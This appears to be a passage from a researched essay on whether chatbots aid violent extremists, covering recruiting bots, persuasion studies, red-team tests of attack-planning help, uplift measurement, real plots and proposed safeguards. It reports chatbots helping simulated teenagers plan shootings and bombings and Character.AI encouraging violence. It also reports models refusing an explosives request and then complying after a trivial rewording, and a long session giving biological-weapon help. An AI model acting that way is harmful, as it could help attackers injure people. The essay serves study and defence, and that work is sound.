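It is uncertain how readily Character.AI would take down an extremist chatbot. The Independent reported Hall's complaint that the company's terms banned users from submitting extremist content but did not cover what its bots generated. The company told the BBC that it prohibited extremism, trained its models to respond safely and let users flag violations. Almost two years later, Allen found many personas based on real extremists still active. By contrast, the company had complied when Disney's lawyers demanded that it remove characters such as Darth Vader and Princess Elsa. In late October 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, which Allen called blunt but welcome.

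### Are extremists taking up the technology?

Allen says terrorists could build such bots, but they apparently haven't. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (September 2025), Wells argued that terrorists and violent extremists had been slow to adopt generative AI of any kind. Islamic State's Khorasan branch attracted attention with AI-generated news bulletins in 2024, but they did not become an established method. An analysis of the UK far right between January and May 2025 found AI-generated content in only about 2% of posts on X.

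Organised criminals adopted AI much faster than terrorists, using it for fraud and fake pornography and trading in "dark" language models without safeguards. Wells uses this comparison to test explanations for the terrorists' slowness. Lack of skill or money is an unconvincing explanation, because many tools are free and easy to use. Content moderation is unlikely to be stopping AI-generated propaganda when so much ordinary propaganda gets through. Old, hierarchical leadership cannot be the whole explanation, because long-established criminal groups have adopted AI. Terrorists may have ideological objections to AI, but Wells also suggests a simpler explanation, that their existing methods may work well enough.

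In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves and Klein (2026) replied the following June that the "ad-hoc" phase seemed to be ending. They reported Telegram channels that teach jihadists about AI, and Islamic State supporters asking one another for advice on dark models. Sovereign citizens, who reject the authority of governments and courts, were sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Neves and Klein also described cybercriminals and violent extremists overlapping in the Com, a loose online network where sellers advertised AI tools for exposing victims' personal details.

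The two essays disagree less than they seem to. Neves and Klein accept that extremists remain "significantly behind" cybercriminals, and Wells expected to see more cases as AI use spread through the population. Wells looked mostly at what extremists had produced, while Neves and Klein looked at how extremists were learning. The newer examples are credible signs of organisation, but without counts they don't show how fast it is growing. One of them, guidance on AI tools from Islamic State's Khorasan branch, dates from June 2025, before Wells published.

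Little of this concerns chatbots that recruit. The only ideological chatbot that Neves and Klein name is Freemanbot, which gives legal advice to sovereign citizens. Its bad advice could lead users into conflict with the courts and deepen their grievances, but they already belong to the movement. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo (2026) also finds no evidence of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation.

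Yeo is more worried about AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks with digital tools. An agent that ran fake social media accounts could look for vulnerable people and contact them first, which would remove the obstacle Allen identified. Yeo wants to forbid AI agents from making unsolicited contact for any purpose. This would be a sweeping rule, and he gives no actual example of the threat, though platforms already have reason to look for fake accounts.

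### Would a recruiting chatbot persuade anyone?

There is good evidence that chatbots can change beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A follow-up by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), found that a model with its safeguards removed was about as effective at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it.

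The follow-up is the closer analogy to an extremist bot, and it suggests that Hall's concern is reasonable. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, and the experimenters measured belief in a claim. Recruiters need people to seek out the conversation, or at least stay in it, and a terrorist recruiter also needs them to accept violence.

Trials of chatbots that steer people away from extremism have involved participants closer to the relevant population. *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes Aldous, a chatbot made by Mythos Labs for rehabilitation programmes. In 2025 the programmes used it with 52 former members of Islamic State and two other jihadist groups in Indonesia and the Philippines. After three months, by the company's figures, 61% showed lower risk and none showed higher risk. The participants knew that the programme's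 administrators would see what they wrote, and 80% still chose to talk to it.

The willingness of so many to talk is interesting, but the fall in risk is weak evidence that the chatbot worked. Champion reports no comparison group, and the men were in rehabilitation programmes that might have lowered their risk without it. They also had an obvious reason to sound reformed. Reoffending would be a firmer measure, but it is too rare to show an effect in a group this small. Champion cites a study of 629 people convicted of terrorism offences in the United States, of whom about 3% reoffended, none with a terrorism offence. At that rate, only one or two of the 52 would reoffend even without Aldous.

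Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, calls chatbots largely untested in preventing extremism. The practitioners he consulted thought chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them, and warned that someone who discovered that the person they were talking to was an AI might never seek help again. A recruiting bot that posed as human would similarly risk losing people who found out.

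A human recruiter also offers more than conversation. Yeo cites Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State who had gone to fight in Syria. He recruited through Facebook and Telegram, where he ran a group for his followers and presented himself as a religious authority. A chatbot can match his informality and patience, but it lacks his experience in Syria and would need other people, real or simulated, to form a group. These limitations may matter less to someone who is mainly lonely, as Chail's attachment to Sarai suggests.

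## Getting attack information from general chatbots

Someone who has already decided on violence may want only information from a chatbot. How much a general chatbot such as ChatGPT helps that person depends on whether it will answer, whether the answer is accurate enough to use, and whether a search engine would work just as well. The tests that get the most press coverage mainly measure whether the chatbot will answer.

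### Will a chatbot answer?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They hinted at violent intent, asked about targets and weapons, and collected 720 responses.

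Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, and only Claude regularly discouraged the user, in 76% of responses. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

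Some of this help was fairly ordinary, such as a map of a high school. A chatbot should not give one to a boy who has hinted at a shooting, and the study is good evidence that most of these products failed to connect the hint with the question. But it is poor evidence that they made anyone more capable of an attack, because such maps are often public anyway. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* also describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour, but still "eyebrow-raising".

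Google and OpenAI replied that their newer models had better safeguards, and Character.AI said its disclaimers tell users the conversations are fictional, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Meta told CNN it had put a fix in place, and Microsoft said its Copilot chatbot had improved, MobileSyrup reported.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study from June 2026, partly checks these replies. It ran 420 multi-turn conversations designed to draw harmful content out of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and 35% of them succeeded. The success rate was only 5% for Meta AI's public app, because a filter blocked requests before the model could answer. It was 67% for Gemini's app, and a newer Gemini release was no better. The audit covered six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill, not attack planning in particular, so it can't confirm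 that Meta's fix worked. Still, Meta AI did very badly in one test and very well in another about six months later, so none of these rankings should be treated as permanent.

The largest test specific to terrorism came out in July 2026. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports how 27 models responded to almost 2,500 single questions in English. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from a harmful one to an innocent one, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. (DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) set the 42% beside the overall figure of 32%, which makes the effect look much smaller than it was.)

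That overall figure is an average over an unusual group of models. Tech Against Terrorism's director explains that 23 of the 27 were open-weight (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Third parties had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of those 23, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions and those two models' compliant answers were all usable, the other 25 averaged about 27%.

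Hadley calls the results a lower bound because the testers never asked follow-up questions or tried again after a refusal. That is a reasonable claim about what a persistent user could get from a particular model. But it doesn't show what users typically get from ChatGPT and its main rivals, because those are closed models and the test included only four closed models.

### Is the answer usable?

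*Artificial Intelligence as a Terrorism Enabler?* (Lakomy, 2023) reports the earliest GNET experiment on this, which is now dated. It tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and Microsoft's Bing Chat between March and May 2023. When given manipulated questions, ChatGPT produced detailed instructions for explosives, and both chatbots gave practical advice on hiding online activity. Both were of little use on firearms and tactics, and ChatGPT made some answers up. By that summer the developers seemed to have patched the jailbreaks.

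*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 27 July 2026) reports tests from February 2026 that needed no technical jailbreak. Researchers at Klempner's employer, Alice, posed as a lone individual who at first only implied harmful intent, and talked to several leading models in their default settings. Chemists and biologists with PhD-level expertise reviewed the output. They counted a failure only when the information was both highly unsafe and actionable. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with dangerous biological material, from acquiring it to using it. In another, a model refused a request about an explosive device, then complied after a trivial rewording.

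The expert review makes this better evidence than an author's screenshots. But Klempner doesn't name the models that failed or say how many conversations the team held, so there is no failure rate. Alice's own summary adds that all the models were closed. Experts, not novices, judged whether the output was usable. Alice also sells red-teaming and training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to publicise failures. An independent repeat of the tests with published failure rates would be very useful.

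Alexe's essay of August 2026 includes a much smaller test. Alexe gave a chatbot on the DeepAI platform a harmless reason for asking how a virus might be spread. It replied with information about the virus's structure and replication that broadly matched the published science but did not amount to complete or directly usable instructions. Alexe thought the information would mean something to a person with relevant training and a laboratory. One author's test of one chatbot can't contradict Klempner's results, but it illustrates that an answer can be accurate and sound alarming without being of much practical help.

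### Does it add anything to a web search?

In one of Lakomy's most worrying results, ChatGPT reproduced instructions that had already appeared in a jihadist magazine. Anyone who had the magazine gained nothing from the chatbot. Researchers call what a chatbot adds "uplift", which Hadley defines as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides.

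Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much the models add to what web searches can find. For each question, an automated system ran equivalent searches and gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Testers then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on.

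This is the most direct evidence against the view that chatbots only repeat what is already online. But it only compares texts, and one answer is an easy threshold to meet when each model was asked about 90 questions. Hadley also argues that looking for a single decisive disclosure misses the cumulative effect of many small pieces of help and encouragement. That may be right, but a test of single questions can't show a cumulative effect.

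A better experiment would give people a task and see who completes it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers gave some of the laboratory's employees an AI reasoning model and a control group only the internet. They assumed that an untrained person's main barrier in biology is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge. Klempner agrees that access to written protocols was never the main obstacle, but argues that a model can now diagnose why a step failed, as a mentor would. Trials with harmless tasks could show how much of a mentor's skill a chatbot can pass on, but they take months to plan and run, and companies may have replaced the model before the results appear.

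### What chatbots supplied in real plots

Wells discusses three incidents from 2025 that come up repeatedly. In January, a man died by suicide in a Tesla Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas. Investigators found that he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and evading the police. In June, police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. He claimed he had "used AI" to help make it, but Wells offers no other evidence of what the AI contributed.

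The third is the stabbing of three girls by a 16-year-old classmate at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May. He reportedly used ChatGPT over several months to work on his manifesto and his plan. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) calls this "a critical inflection point" and AI a "force multiplier" for lone attackers. That seems too strong for this case, because a knife attack on classmates needs no technical knowledge and the best-established use of the chatbot was to help write the manifesto.

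Alexe also describes a plot that police in Gujarat, India, disrupted in November 2025. A doctor allegedly working for a handler from Islamic State's Khorasan branch was trying to produce the poison ricin, and researched ingredients and suppliers with search engines and at least one chatbot. He had not managed to isolate the poison. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the preparations were generally crude.

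Broader counts show that such use is spreading. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found that plotters used AI to learn about explosives and security, picture the planned attack and refine their tactics. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 cases of operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The death count covers attacks whose perpetrators had used AI, whether or not it made a difference.

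Wells concluded in September 2025 that no public case showed AI providing an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise. Some of the growth in cases since then probably just reflects wider use of AI, as Wells had expected. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers had used a chatbot and 28% did so every day, so it is not surprising when a teenage attacker turns out to have used one. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, similarly told DW that more attacks will involve AI, but that this doesn't mean there will be more attacks, or more successful ones.

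Wells's conclusion seems right for the cases that were public at the time, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to the present. Models have become much more capable since September 2025, and the authorities often don't publish what a chatbot replied, so outsiders might not recognise a case in which the chatbot made a real difference.

### Does AI keep plotters from giving up?

Klempner's argument could hold even if Wells is right. A chatbot that offers nothing new might still save a plotter enough effort to matter, because many people who start planning an attack give up when it becomes difficult. Klempner estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles.

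If half of the people plotting an attack give up each time the effort required doubles, then of 1,000 who start, 500 remain at twice the original effort, 250 at four times and 125 at eight times. A chatbot that cut the effort from eight times the original level to twice would raise the number remaining from 125 to 500, even if all the information it gave was available elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the drop-out rate, as the same calculation with other rates shows.

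| Share dropping out at each doubling | Left at twice the effort | Left at eight times | Increase if AI cuts the effort from eight times to twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 512 | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 500 | 125 | 4-fold |
| 80% | 200 | 8 | 25-fold |

Klempner states the 50% rate as a fact but gives no data for it. The essay does cite a study of lone actors from 1990 to 2012, in which 52.9% were socially isolated. That gives some support to the idea that they lacked a mentor, but it doesn't show how quickly they gave up. Useful data would be hard to collect, since a person who quietly abandons a plot rarely leaves a record.

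Technical models of misuse depend on the same quantity and also lack measurements of it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the damage from a successful one and the chance of success. The chance of success depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying, which the model takes from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also relies on estimates, from its author, six subject experts and five experienced forecasters, and calls for better evidence.

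It is plausible that making a task easier leads more people to persist with it, as Klempner argues, but the 50% is a guess. The rule also covers only persistence, and many of the 500 who carry on could still fail, as the doctor in India did. Klempner uses the rule again to argue that safeguards on closed models are worth having, because switching to an open-weight model and removing its safeguards would double the effort. Even if that were true, half of the plotters would still switch, and the effort may be smaller than Klempner assumes because models with their safeguards removed already circulate.

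### The remedies and what they cost

Klempner wants companies to reserve advanced scientific help for users who have to some degree verified their identity, partly because people behave differently when they think someone could identify them. Baumgartner proposes similar tiers, with limits on how often a user can ask sensitive questions. Verification would make it harder for a banned user to open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. But it would also shut out people without the right documents and create a record of who asked what that a hacker or a repressive government would want. In 2023, Lakomy's proposals included asking for card details at registration and making public everything a platform generates. Publishing everything would be disproportionate for chatbots, because people discuss their health and their marriages with them.

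Another proposal is to judge a conversation as a whole. Klempner notes that a model that refuses one stage of a plot but helps with the next has only "divided its compliance". Checking where the conversation is heading would address the failure in the 54-page session, and unlike Varga's proposed monitoring over months, it need not involve storing the conversation or reporting anyone. It would also lead to more mistaken refusals for novelists, chemistry students and others whose questions look worse together than apart. Steel and colleagues argue that competition largely corrects this kind of mistake because frustrated users leave, but that no similar pressure pushes companies to make products safer. If so, companies left to themselves will tend to check too little.

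When companies keep logs, Alexe wants them to record events, such as a cluster of questions about toxins, and study pseudonymised totals without reading transcripts. This protects privacy but removes much of the context that would distinguish a toxicology student from someone planning an attack.

Nearly everyone recommends red-teaming, and Clymer and colleagues show how it can do more than list failures. The developer measures how long skilled testers need to get a set of harmful requests answered, and compares that with the time the answers would save a novice. If a chatbot would save a plotter ten days of work but getting past its safeguards takes twelve, the plotter has no reason to use it. Testing has to continue after release because users find and share new jailbreaks, so the developer needs a permanent supply of skilled testers. In the paper's example, the developer has a month to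 respond when the risk rises. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly cautious estimates would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

These measures all depend on a company controlling access to the model, and nobody has that control once the model's files are public. Hadley therefore wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before releasing an open-weight model, publish the result, and restrict or withhold a highly capable model if its safeguards can be removed. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test. Restricting or withholding models would hurt people who chose open models for privacy, cost or independence from the big companies, and Hadley considers open models a considerable good.
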